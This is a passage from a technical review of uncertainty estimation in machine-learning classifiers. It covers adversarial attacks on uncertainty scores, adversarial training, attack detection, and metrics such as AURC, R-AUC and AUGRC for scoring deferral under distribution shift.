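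The study also compared ways of estimating uncertainty on unshifted images. Disagreement among predictions for flipped and rotated copies of each image gave an error-ranking AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.833 for an ensemble of five models and 0.722 for dropout. Such disagreement is close to a robustness measure, so this is limited evidence that robustness can help find errors. However, Maganti reports the blur test for only one measure, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold under a strong shift.

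### Three goals for an attacker

An attacker who faces a system with deferral might want any of three things:

- **A confident wrong answer.** The predicted label changes and uncertainty stays low, so the system accepts the error instead of deferring it.
- **Distorted uncertainty with the label unchanged.** Correct predictions become less confident and wrong ones more confident. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced this goal. Their example is a lender that grants loans only when its model is most confident. The attacker wants it to lend to people who will default, and since accuracy doesn't change, a lender who monitors accuracy sees nothing wrong.
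- **Distorted uncertainty whatever the label.** Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, consider an attacker who simply lowers uncertainty everywhere, so that nobody checks the doubtful cases, or raises it everywhere, so that reviewers drown in work.

The second goal, unlike the third, requires the attacker to know the right answers or to have another model that is good at guessing them.

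An attacker can distort uncertainty estimates with much smaller input changes than it takes to flip a label. Suppose that in a two-class task, a correct prediction has 95% confidence and a wrong one has 90%, which correspond to logit gaps of 2.94 and 2.20. If the attacker can change the gap by 1 for each unit of change in the input, flipping the labels takes changes of 2.94 and 2.20. Ranking the wrong prediction above the correct one takes a change of only a little over 0.37 to each input, lowering the correct prediction's gap and raising the wrong one's until both have about 93% confidence. A deferral rule that relies on this ranking can therefore fail even when a large robustness radius protects the labels.

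### How much the uncertainty measures degraded

Galil and El-Yaniv tested their attack on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Their main score is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all deferral thresholds. The table shows this score for attackers who had full knowledge of the model and could change each pixel value by at most the stated amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. ResNet50 and VGG16 are common image networks.

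| Model and uncertainty measure | No attack | Changes up to 0.0005 | Changes up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, top probability | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet50s | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| VGG16, top probability | 8.1% | 36.2% | 57.2% |
| VGG16, dropout with 30 runs | 8.6% | 33.4% | 50.3% |

ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 76% throughout. Random confidence scores would give an average error rate of 24% among accepted predictions, so with changes of up to 0.0005 the model's confidence was already slightly worse than random. Ranking every error ahead of every correct prediction, the worst possible order, would give 58%, and the larger attack came close to that. Ensembles resisted the smaller changes better but barely resisted the larger ones.

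These figures overstate what an attacker could do with ordinary image files. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale, so rounding would erase it. Even the larger attack changed pixels by less than one step on average. But Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked models they could only query for labels, using other networks as stand-ins. With average changes of about five steps, ResNet50's score rose to 45.7%. An ensemble of five reached 38.1% when the stand-ins were also ResNet50s, and 29.1% when they were other kinds of network.

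SelectiveNet learns both which inputs to reject and how to classify the rest, but it is also vulnerable to attack. One version accepted 65% of CIFAR-10 images and misclassified 0.12% of those. Under attack, at the same acceptance rate, it misclassified about 8%.

Ledda and colleagues ranked the methods differently from Galil and El-Yaniv. They lowered the uncertainty of CIFAR-10 classifiers, with changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, and found ensembles of five the easiest to manipulate and dropout the hardest. The variance between predictions fell to around one millionth for ensembles and one ten-thousandth for dropout. The rankings may differ because the studies measured different things. A user who defers the most uncertain tenth of cases needs to know which cases have the largest variances, not how small the variances are, and Galil and El-Yaniv's score is much closer to measuring that.

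In one test, Ledda and colleagues checked which images models reject first, using a mixture of 600 images from CIFAR-10 and 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the models had never learned. Without an attack, the models mostly rejected the CIFAR-100 images first, as they should. As the attack on those images grew stronger, the models began to reject the CIFAR-10 images first. A fourth method, which measures how far an input lies from the typical member of each class, also got worse quickly, even with small changes to the input. It is especially easy to attack because moving an input towards a wrong class both makes the label wrong and lowers the uncertainty.

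### Models that output evidence

Dirichlet-based models seemed a promising alternative because a single run of one network gives both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, without an ensemble. They output an amount of evidence αₖ for each class rather than a probability. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the total evidence. Evidence of 50 and 50 for two classes gives the same even odds as 1 and 1, but 50 and 50 means the training data contained many similar inputs with mixed labels, while 1 and 1 means there is almost no evidence for either class.

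*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four such models on CIFAR-10. On unattacked images, the models scored 93 to 99 out of 100 at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. The scores fell to between 8 and 38 after ordinary attacks with a total change of 0.5, which targeted the predicted label rather than the uncertainty estimate. Part of this drop reflects lower accuracy, because the score also falls when fewer predictions are correct.

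When Kopetzki and colleagues attacked the uncertainty estimates directly, the models could no longer tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which they had not learned to classify. The best model's score on this task fell from 83 to 29 when the attack made familiar images look unfamiliar, and to 21 when it made unfamiliar images look familiar. Predicting a distribution over class probabilities gave a richer description of uncertainty, but the description was just as easy to manipulate.

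### Whether adversarial training helps

Adversarial training aims to keep labels stable. In 2026, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, argued that it also limits how far an attacker can move uncertainty. They give a proof for two classes. Suppose a case belongs to class A with true probability z, and an attacker can shift the model's probability by β in either direction. Ordinary training leads the model to output z. Adversarial training leads it to choose the probability α that minimises the loss after the attack:

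−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the model outputs 0.82 instead of 0.9. Because the model is underconfident, an attacker has to raise its confidence further to make it nearly certain. To make it highly uncertain, the attacker has to push the input towards the boundary between classes, which adversarial training also makes hard.

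The proof assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between model and attacker. Still, 21 of the 23 adversarially trained classifiers in the experiments were underconfident on ordinary images. This result is more consistent than the mixed findings on adversarial training and calibration described earlier.

For each image, Ledda and colleagues pushed the entropy as high and as low as they could and called the difference the uncertainty span. On CIFAR-10, excluding one model for which they consider the attack unreliable, the average span was between 15% and 40% of the maximum entropy. On ImageNet, it was between 20% and 33%. An attacker could therefore still change these models' uncertainty substantially, but not across the full range.

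It is harder to tell how much of this is due to adversarial training, because the results include no classifier trained without it. They do include an undefended model for segmentation. Attacks could move that model's uncertainty on almost any image from near zero to close to the maximum of 3.04, with an average span of 2.64. The span for the adversarially trained model was 0.25. This roughly tenfold difference suggests that adversarial training limits how far attacks can move uncertainty, though the two models also had different architectures, which may explain part of the gap.

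A small span is not necessarily a good sign. Dividing all logits by a very large constant would push every prediction towards maximum entropy and shrink the span to almost nothing, without making a two-class ranking any harder to disturb. One of the models with the smallest spans may be an example, since its confidence on ordinary images averaged about 39 points below its accuracy. A better test is whether uncertainty still separates the right cases after an attack. Ledda and colleagues ran such a test on six of the CIFAR-10 models, using an attack that tried to make images from unfamiliar classes pass as familiar. The AUROC for telling the two kinds apart was between 0.82 and 0.84 without an attack. Under attack, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the models and to 0.35 for the sixth. The sixth model kept 64% accuracy under ordinary attacks, about the same as some of the others,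 so robust labels did not guarantee robust uncertainty.

Galil and El-Yaniv had earlier concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection, though their results are slightly more favorable than that. With changes of up to 0.0005, the average error rate among accepted predictions was 14% for an adversarially trained network and 29% for its ordinary counterpart. With changes of up to 0.005, the rates were 57% and 55%, respectively. They tested only one adversarially trained network, and its training method uses adversarial inputs mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Testing their attack on the ranking against the strongest robust classifiers would settle the disagreement, but none of these studies includes that experiment.

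For Dirichlet-based models, Kopetzki and colleagues found that adversarial training tended to protect uncertainty on either familiar or foreign images, but not both. They adapted randomized smoothing to certify that a model would keep classifying an image as familiar or foreign under small changes. One adversarially trained model was certifiably right about 99.8% of familiar images and no foreign ones with a small amount of noise, but the reverse happened with twice the noise, when it was right about no familiar images and all foreign ones, so in effect it put every image in the same category at each noise level. Training on noisy images instead gave more balanced results for the other three models, which had between half and four fifths of familiar images certified, but no setting did equally well on both kinds.

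### Detecting attacks by their uncertainty

Researchers once hoped that uncertainty would reveal attacks, because adversarial inputs are unusual and an attack that stops just across the boundary between two classes leaves the model almost evenly split. Ledda and colleagues recount that in 2017 Feinman and colleagues used the variance under dropout to detect adversarial images on CIFAR-10, catching 96% of them with false alarms on only 1% of ordinary images. Even at these rates, most alarms would be false where attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, 100,000 images contain 100 attacks, and the detector would flag 96 of them along with 999 ordinary images.

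The bigger problem was that attackers could adapt. The same year, Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that lowered the variance while changing the label. It got past this detector 98% of the time, though it had to change the images noticeably. In 2018 Grosse and colleagues described attacks that gave the wrong class more than 95% confidence without raising uncertainty above its level for the original image.

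An attack designed only to change the label may also evade a detector based on uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues observed that during such an attack, uncertainty rises as the input approaches and crosses the decision boundary, then falls as the input moves deeper into the wrong class. If a two-class model starts out 95% confident and the gap between its class scores changes at a steady rate, the model is evenly split at the robustness radius, where the label flips, and 95% confident in the wrong answer at twice that distance. A detector that flags high uncertainty therefore misses attacks that push the input well past the boundary, though it catches those that barely cross it.

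The results for Dirichlet-based models fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, larger adversarial changes to an image were harder to detect, although Kopetzki and colleagues had expected them to be easier because they take the image further from the training data. One model's detection score fell from 67 for changes of size 0.2 to 42 for size 0.5 and 33 for size 1. A useless detector scores 50 if attacked and ordinary images are equally common, so at the two larger sizes the model rated the attacked images as more normal than the originals. Adversarial training made the predicted labels more robust but did not improve detection.

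There were exceptions. Two of the four models were better at detecting a weaker attack, which takes a single step instead of many small ones. On a table of sensor readings from electric motors, the model that estimates how common each kind of input was in training scored 99 for the largest changes. Such a model may be able to recognise readings far outside the normal range, which is easier with a few dozen sensor values than with thousands of pixels.

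High uncertainty is therefore still a reason to check an input and may catch careless attackers, but low uncertainty is no evidence that an input is genuine. A detector's success rate means little unless the detector was tested against attackers who knew about it. Kopetzki and colleagues argue that detection is the wrong aim when the changes are small. They think a good model should still call a slightly altered picture of a frog a frog, as a person would, instead of declining to answer.

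## Curves that score error and uncertainty together on shifted data

Distribution shift can damage a model's accuracy, its ranking of predictions by uncertainty, or both. Comparing models on shifted data therefore takes two numbers or a way to combine them. The usual way to combine them is to defer predictions one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and plot how much error remains. The area under this curve depends on both accuracy and ranking, which is convenient for a leaderboard but makes the result hard to interpret.

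### How to draw the curves

Both kinds of curve need a test set with known answers. The steps for an accuracy-rejection curve are:

1. Sort the predictions from most to least certain.
2. Compute the accuracy on all of them.
3. Remove the least certain prediction and compute the accuracy on the rest.
4. Repeat step 3 until one prediction remains, and plot accuracy against the share removed.

The AU-ARC is the average height of this curve, so higher is better. Many papers instead plot a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate against the share of predictions kept. The area under that curve, the AURC, is 1 − AU-ARC, so lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends allowing losses other than the error rate, because accuracy is often a poor guide when some classes are rare or when the model labels individual pixels.

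An error-retention curve uses the same order, but deferred cases still count, each with the correct answer, as if an expert had taken it over. The curve shows the total error on the whole test set as the model keeps more of its predictions. The R-AUC is the average height of this curve, and lower is better.

Either curve works for any measure that ranks predictions. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025), for example, plots accuracy-rejection curves for both robustness measures and uncertainty measures.

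Models often give many cases a confidence of exactly 1, and the handling of these ties can affect the results. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes one program that put tied cases in an arbitrary order, which made the AURC noisy. Another let the error drop to zero below the smallest share of cases that a threshold could select, which favoured methods with many ties at the top. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids the arbitrary order by averaging over all possible orders of the tied cases.

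### Two models and five predictions

Suppose two models each make five predictions, ranked from most to least certain. Model A gets the third and fifth wrong, and model B gets only the first wrong.

| Predictions kept | A: accuracy on those kept | B: accuracy on those kept | A: total error | B: total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
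| 4 | 75% | 75% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **AU-ARC 0.80** | **AU-ARC 0.54** | **R-AUC 0.16** | **R-AUC 0.20** |

B is more accurate than A, at 80% against 60%, but A has the better AU-ARC and R-AUC because most of its errors are on inputs that would be deferred early. B's only error is on the input that would be deferred last.

Which model is better depends on how many of the five predictions the user acts on, and neither area shows this. A is better if the user acts on one or two, B is better if the user acts on all five, and they tie at three or four.

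R-AUC also scores a model together with its uncertainty measure. If B's user deferred cases at random instead of by confidence, B's R-AUC would average 0.12, which is better than A's 0.16. So B may just need a different uncertainty measure. A third model whose only error was its second most confident prediction would have the same R-AUC as A, despite being 20 points more accurate.

Neither curve depends on the size of the uncertainty estimates, only on their order, so a good R-AUC is no evidence of good calibration.

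### The Shifts benchmarks

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) built a large benchmark around these curves, mostly with data from the Russian technology company Yandex. Earlier work had usually tested robustness by the drop in accuracy on shifted data, and uncertainty by whether it could be used to separate shifted inputs from familiar ones. Malinin and colleagues called these "two halves of a common whole". A model should stay accurate under shift, and where it can't, its uncertainty should be high enough for a person to take over. They argued that R-AUC measures both, because better predictions or a better ranking by uncertainty will reduce it.

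The benchmark had three tasks, and Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts 2.0*, added two more.

| Task | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and precipitation | Tropical, dry and mild climates, September to April | Snowy and polar climates, May to July |
| English to Russian translation | Mostly news and parliamentary text | Reddit posts |
| Paths of vehicles near a self-driving car | Moscow, dry weather | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including wet weather |
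| Multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans (2022) | Four sites in France and the Netherlands | Lausanne |
| Engine power of a cargo ship (2022) | Some wind speeds and periods | Other wind speeds and periods |

Every model did worse on the shifted data. An ensemble of ten weather models predicted the precipitation class correctly 68% of the time on familiar data and 47% on shifted data. For temperature, using an ensemble improved the ranking of cases by uncertainty much more than it improved accuracy. On the full test set, the ensemble's mean squared error was about 14% lower than a single model's, but its R-AUC was 42% lower (1.34 against 2.32). Deferring cases in random order would give a single model an R-AUC of 2.33, half its mean squared error, so its own uncertainty estimates were almost useless for reducing squared error.

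On the self-driving task, two real ensembles differed in the same way as models A and B. One had a higher average loss than the other (65.2 against 56.7) but a lower R-AUC (10.6 against 15.2), and Malinin and colleagues concluded that the first ensemble's uncertainty estimates were more informative. They also found that the best uncertainty measure for detecting errors was not the best for detecting shift. On the precipitation task, mutual information was much better than confidence at recognising shifted inputs (an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.66) but slightly worse at finding wrong predictions.

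*Shifts 2.0* reports similar cases, including one on brain scans that compares a single network with an ensemble made by running the network five times with dropout. On the scans from Lausanne, the ensemble was less accurate, with a Dice score (adjusted for lesion volume) of 50.1 against 54.4, but its R-AUC was better, at 7.9 against 9.7. Malinin and colleagues credit this kind of result to the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. However, they ranked the single network's predictions by entropy and the ensemble's by a measure of disagreement, so the comparison changes both the model and the uncertainty measure.

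On simulated ship data covering unusual combinations of conditions, an ensemble of neural networks had a typical error of 1,427 kW, compared with 1,204 kW for an ensemble of hand-built symbolic models. The neural networks still had a slightly better (lower) R-AUC, 4.20 versus 4.41, because their uncertainty estimates identified more of their large errors.

These examples support the claim that R-AUC responds to both accuracy and uncertainty. The claim that it measures robustness is weaker. Robustness to shift usually means that performance falls little when the data change, and R-AUC does not measure that fall. A model can lower its R-AUC on the mixed test set just by improving on familiar data.

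Mixing familiar and shifted data can also make a model's uncertainty ranking look better than it is. Suppose half the test cases are familiar and half are shifted, and a model gets 90% of the familiar cases right but only 50% of the shifted ones. It gives every familiar case the same low uncertainty and every shifted case the same high uncertainty. On the mixed set, its R-AUC is 0.10, well below the 0.15 for a random order. But at a new hospital where every case is shifted, all cases have the same uncertainty, so deferring by uncertainty is no better than deferring at random. Separate curves for familiar and shifted data would show the problem.

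### The F1 version

Malinin and colleagues conceded in 2021 that R-AUC can depend more on accuracy than on ranking, especially when most errors are of similar size. They therefore added a second metric. It starts by calling a prediction acceptable if its error is below a fixed limit, such as one degree for temperature. For each share of predictions kept, one then computes:

- precision P, the share of the kept predictions that are acceptable
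- recall R, the share of all acceptable predictions that are among those kept
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1-AUC is the average of F1 over all shares, and higher is better. It is 0.71 for model A and 0.51 for model B.

F1-AUC has a serious flaw, which is that it can score a more accurate model lower. A model that gets all five predictions right scores 0.709, slightly below the 0.715 of model A, which gets two wrong. When the flawless model keeps only one prediction, its recall is low because it leaves out four acceptable ones, while a model with fewer acceptable predictions has fewer to leave out. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that even with a perfect ranking, F1-AUC rises with accuracy only up to about 56% and then falls. The metric is therefore unreliable for comparing accurate models, although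 it may still be useful for comparing uncertainty measures on the same model.

### Using the size of the uncertainty

Because error-retention curves ignore the size of the uncertainty estimates, Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, proposed multiplying each squared error by the model's uncertainty about that prediction:

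MWSE = (1/N) Σ (predicted − true)² × uncertainty

For the Shifts temperature data, they plotted this mean weighted squared error against the share of predictions kept. The gap between the ensemble's curve and the single model's widened as the share grew, and they inferred that the ensemble was more responsive to shift.

Neither a high nor a low MWSE is clearly good. If two predictions have squared errors of 1 and 9 and matching uncertainties of 1 and 9, the MWSE is 41. If the uncertainties are swapped, it is 9. A better match between error and uncertainty raises the score, but so do larger errors, and a model that always reports zero uncertainty scores 0. Lakara and colleagues recommend MWSE only as a secondary metric, alongside the ordinary curve.

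Their other proposals include the ratio of the typical error to the typical stated uncertainty, which should stay near 1 along the whole curve. This is easier to interpret, since a ratio of 2 means that errors are typically twice the stated uncertainty. They also report a new uncertainty measure that lowers a single model's R-AUC from 1.89 to 0.77. It adds a term for the predicted variance to (x − μ)²/2σ², where μ and σ² are the predicted mean and variance. If x were the model's own prediction, the fraction would be zero and the order of the cases would hardly change. The improvement suggests that x is the true temperature, in which case nobody could compute the measure before knowing that temperature.

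### Robustness with uncertain cases excluded

Another way to combine the two properties is to measure robustness only on predictions that a model makes with enough certainty. A 2024 method does this for Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over their weights and so produce a range of outputs for each input, much like an ensemble. The method labels predictions that are too uncertain "unknown" and excludes them. It tests natural variations in the input instead of attacks. Users specify how likely each variation is and how much error they can tolerate, and the method penalizes errors above that limit.

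Scoring only the predictions left after uncertain ones are excluded matches how a system with deferral works, since an uncertain prediction does no direct harm if nobody acts on it. But more cases may be excluded as the inputs get worse. Suppose a model keeps 90% of ordinary images but only 5% of very dark ones, and is right on 95% of those it keeps in each group. Measured on the remaining predictions, the model looks perfectly robust, but someone else has to handle 95% of the dark images. The share excluded at each level of alteration therefore matters as much as the accuracy. An accuracy-rejection curve avoids this problem because it compares models with the same share of cases removed.

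### Confident errors and AUGRC

AU-ARC and R-AUC differ in how much weight they give to a confident error. With N predictions, an error in place t raises the AURC by

(1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)

because it is one of t predictions when the model keeps t, one of t + 1 when it keeps t + 1, and so on. The same error raises the R-AUC by (N − t + 1)/N². With 1,000 predictions, an error in first place counts about eleven times as much as an error in the middle under AURC, but only twice as much under R-AUC.

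Traub and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, one method had a worse AURC than another despite having higher accuracy and a better ranking. This was mostly because of four very confident errors out of 446. Such errors tended to occur on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so the AURC partly measured mistakes in the test set.

The proposed replacement for AURC is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. At each threshold, this curve plots the cases that the system accepts and gets wrong as a share of all cases, not just of the accepted ones. An error-retention curve plots the same quantity, so AUGRC is the same as R-AUC when every error counts as 1. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six image datasets. In the CIFAR-10 case, the method with the four confident errors rose from eighth to third.

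Traub and colleagues also derived a formula that separates the two ingredients:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

Here acc is accuracy and AUROC is the error-ranking AUROC. The second term is the score with a perfect ranking, and the first is the penalty for ranking mistakes. For models A and B the formula gives 0.12 and 0.18 instead of 0.16 and 0.20, because it assumes straight lines between the points, starting from zero. This difference disappears in large test sets. The score always improves when AUROC rises at fixed accuracy and when accuracy rises at fixed AUROC, and neither is true of AURC.

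The formula also shows that accuracy can dominate the AUGRC. In the earlier example of three hospitals, the AUGRC is 0.09 at the original hospital, 0.24 at A and 0.28 at B. Most of the increase from the original hospital comes from the drop in accuracy from 75% to 45%. Deferral is useful at A and useless at B, but that difference changes the AUGRC by only 0.04.

One can apply the same formula to published scores. On the Shifts precipitation task, single models had an R-AUC of 0.180 and an accuracy of 55.5%, while the ensemble had an R-AUC of 0.164 and an accuracy of 57.3%. These figures imply error-ranking AUROCs of about 0.67 and 0.70, so roughly half of the ensemble's improvement in R-AUC came from higher accuracy and half from better ranking.

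Papers don't always separate better uncertainty estimates from lower error. In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026), adversarial training reduced a segmentation model's average AURC from 0.102 to 0.092 across 23 shifted datasets, with improvements on 19 of them. The paper treats this as evidence of better uncertainty estimates, but fewer segmentation errors would also have reduced the AURC. Reporting accuracy and the error-ranking AUROC alongside the AURC would show which had improved, with little extra work.

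### Operating points and decisions

Both areas average over every possible amount of deferral, including amounts that no user would choose. If a hospital can review at most 5% of its cases, a model's performance when it defers 90% of them is irrelevant. The simplest fix is to report the error at a few realistic points. Malinin and colleagues reported F1 with 95% of predictions kept, because they wanted models to reject no more than 5% of inputs. *ShiftGuard* gives the error rate with 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% kept. Traub and colleagues instead suggest a partial AUGRC that covers only the relevant range.

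Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, raise a more basic objection. They call a metric aligned with a type of decision if, for some weighting of the possible costs, it always ranks models in the same order as their average payoff. They prove that R-AUC is not aligned with decisions like a doctor's choice to treat every patient whose probability of disease is above a threshold. The total payoff of those decisions is a sum over patients, so whether changing one patient's probability helps doesn't depend on the other patients. Whether the change improves R-AUC can depend on them, because R-AUC uses each prediction's place in the order. They also prove that R-AUC is not aligned with deferring numerical predictions at a fixed cost per case, or with picking the most promising few from a long list.

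R-AUC is exactly the expected error if an expert who is always right takes a fixed share of the cases and every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Few real users are in that position, but some have a limited number of reviewers, and for them a partial area under the curve or a single point on it is a reasonable measure.

In a test with real data, Schneider and colleagues ranked models by how much a wind farm would earn if it bid for electricity sales only when the forecast was certain enough. They compared this ranking with the rankings from several metrics using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median for R-AUC was −0.07. Their own metrics, which average the payoff of a chosen type of decision over plausible costs, reached 0.16. This was the best result but still weak, and the values ranged from below zero to about 0.4 over repeated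 samples. The wind farm's payoffs differed a lot from those of the decisions behind their metrics. A user who knows the actual payoffs would do better to compute them directly.

### Curves for adversarial inputs

Researchers have also computed these areas for attacked inputs, sometimes under other names. Galil and El-Yaniv's main score is AURC, and Sournac and colleagues' score for comparing adversarial training methods fits the definition of AUGRC. Each result applies only to the attack used.

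These curves hold the size of the attack fixed and vary the share of predictions kept. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, proposed a curve that instead varies how large a change must be before the classifier may reject the input. Let ε be the largest change an attacker can make, and let α run from 0 to 1. A case counts as an error if either of these is possible:

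- some change of size up to ε leads the classifier to accept a wrong label
- some change of size up to αε leads it to give a wrong label or reject the input

At α = 0, rejecting an input counts as an error only if it is the original, unaltered input. At α = 1, rejection never helps, and the curve gives ordinary accuracy under attack.

The curve can reveal classifiers that look robust because they reject almost everything unusual. One existing method, tested on images of handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, had 75.5% accuracy under attack when it could reject any altered image. It rejected only 1.8% of unaltered images. But for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected some version with pixel changes no larger than 0.02, which a person would barely notice. Its accuracy on the curve therefore falls from 75.5% at α = 0 to at most 0.7% at α = 0.05.

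Chen and colleagues also show how to convert the curve into a total loss for any rejection cost that shrinks as the change gets larger. Their training method reduced this loss by at least 7.3% on CIFAR-10 compared with earlier methods. But each curve describes a classifier with one fixed rejection rule, so choosing an uncertainty threshold requires drawing a new curve for every candidate.

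## Measuring how much model error a prediction can tolerate

Tolerance to model error can also be used to rank predictions for deferral. It is how wrong a model's learned probabilities could be before its prediction would change. In a seminar talk titled *Robustness Quantification*, De Bock (2025) contrasts this with an uncertainty measure, which estimates how much the learned distribution actually differs from the one behind the new data.

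### Growing a set of distributions

The idea comes from imprecise probability, a branch of statistics that describes uncertainty with a set of distributions instead of a single one. A set-based classifier returns every class that is the most probable under at least one distribution in the set. If the probability of malignancy ranges from 0.55 to 0.8 across the set, the classifier returns only "malignant". If it ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, the classifier returns both "malignant" and "benign". *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) cites a 2008 finding by Corani and Zaffalon that ordinary classifiers tend to make more mistakes on the cases where a set-based classifier returns several classes.

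Set-based classifiers require choosing a set size, and any choice is somewhat arbitrary. Measuring tolerance to model error avoids this choice by starting with only the learned distribution, enlarging the set, and recording the size at which another class first becomes possible.

De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci proposed this in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models* (2014), with an example showing why all the probabilities should vary together. A is true with probability 0.45. B is true with probability 0.2 if A is true, and 0.9 if A is false. The most likely combination is "A false, B true", at 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, and the runner-up is "A true, B false", at 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. Changing any one or two of the three probabilities by 0.06 leaves the first combination ahead. But changing all three by 0.05 can make the two combinations equally likely, at 0.5 × 0.85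 = 0.425, so the tolerance is 0.05. De Bock and colleagues applied the method to recognising facial muscle movements in photographs and to several public datasets, and found that predictions with higher tolerance were more often correct.

*Credal Sum-Product Networks* (Mauá, Cozman and colleagues, 2017) tested models that build a probability distribution from layers of sums and products, using 700 images of handwritten digits. The median tolerance to changes in the weights of the sums was 0.0363 for correct predictions and 0.0029 for wrong ones. The median margin between the top two probabilities was nearly the same for both, at 0.0909 and 0.0880. However, the models were right 99.3% of the time, so a test set of 350 images contained only two or three errors. Even the largest margin was 0.33, which seems oddly low for such an accurate classifier, so the margin may have been an unusually weak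 baseline.

*Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness* (Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos, 2018) used the measure as a deferral rule, passing a case to another classifier when the current prediction tolerated too little model error. In 2020, Correia and colleagues extended the calculation to generative forests, collections of decision trees that together define a probability distribution.

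### The global measure

All of this work used generative classifiers, which learn the joint probability of each class and input. In a medical model, this could be the probability that a random patient has both a certain disease and a particular set of test results. The classifier predicts the class with the highest joint probability for the input. Dividing each class's joint probability by the sum over all classes gives the probability of that class given the input, and the predicted class's probability is the confidence.

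To vary the learned distribution p, Detavernier and De Bock mostly use epsilon-contamination, which *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) lists among the most common models in robust statistics. The set contains every mixture

(1 − ε) × p + ε × q

where q can be any distribution at all. At ε = 0 the set contains only p, and at ε = 1 it contains every distribution.

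Let p₁ and p₂ now stand for the joint probabilities of the top two classes with the input, and let D = p₁ − p₂. The mixture most harmful to the prediction puts all of q on the runner-up class together with this exact input. The top class then has (1 − ε)p₁ and the runner-up has (1 − ε)p₂ + ε. They tie when ε = (1 − ε)D, so

global tolerance = D / (1 + D)

Detavernier and De Bock proved this formula in 2025. Because D is at most 1, the tolerance is at most 0.5.

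Suppose there are only two classes, and their joint probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02 for one input and 0.0006 and 0.0002 for another. Confidence is 75% for both inputs, but D is 0.04 for the first and 0.0004 for the second. The tolerances are therefore 0.0385 and 0.0004, so the first is about 96 times the second. D differs because it equals the ordinary confidence margin multiplied by the probability of the input. The margin is 0.5 in both cases, but the first input has a probability of 0.08 and the second 0.0008.

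Low tolerance for rare inputs is often a sensible warning, since the model has probably seen few similar cases and may have learned their probabilities badly. But the probability of the input can easily outweigh the margin:

| Prediction | Probability of the input | Confidence | Global tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common input, clear winner | 0.08 | 75% | 0.0385 |
| Common input, near tie | 0.08 | 52% | 0.0032 |
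| Rare input, near certainty | 0.0008 | 99% | 0.0008 |
| Rare input, clear winner | 0.0008 | 75% | 0.0004 |

The near tie has four times the tolerance of the near certainty. If the learned probabilities are right, the near tie is wrong 48% of the time and the near certainty 1% of the time. A user who deferred cases with the lowest global tolerance first would defer the near certainty before the near tie. Global tolerance is therefore a poor substitute for confidence where the model has learned its probabilities well.

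The global tolerance also depends on how many features describe each input. Adding a coin flip to every patient's record halves the probability of every input and so roughly halves the global tolerance, even though the flip is unrelated to the disease. With ten coin flips, a tolerance of 0.0385 falls to 0.00004. If a feature is continuous, such as an exact blood pressure, any single input typically has probability zero, and every tolerance is zero.

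### The local measure for naive Bayes

A naive Bayes classifier is a generative model that treats the features as independent once the class is known. The joint probability is therefore the probability of the class multiplied by the probability of each feature value given that class. For these models, Detavernier and De Bock also define a local measure, which contaminates each factor's distribution separately, with the same ε for all of them, rather than the joint distribution as a whole.

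In the worst case, every factor for the predicted class shrinks from p to (1 − ε)p, while every factor for the other class grows to (1 − ε)p + ε. After dividing both products by the common powers of 1 − ε and writing t = ε/(1 − ε), the two classes tie when

(product of the predicted class's factors) = (product of the other class's factors, each increased by t)

With more than two classes, the first rival class to tie with the predicted class determines the local tolerance. The right-hand side increases with t, so bisection can find the solution.

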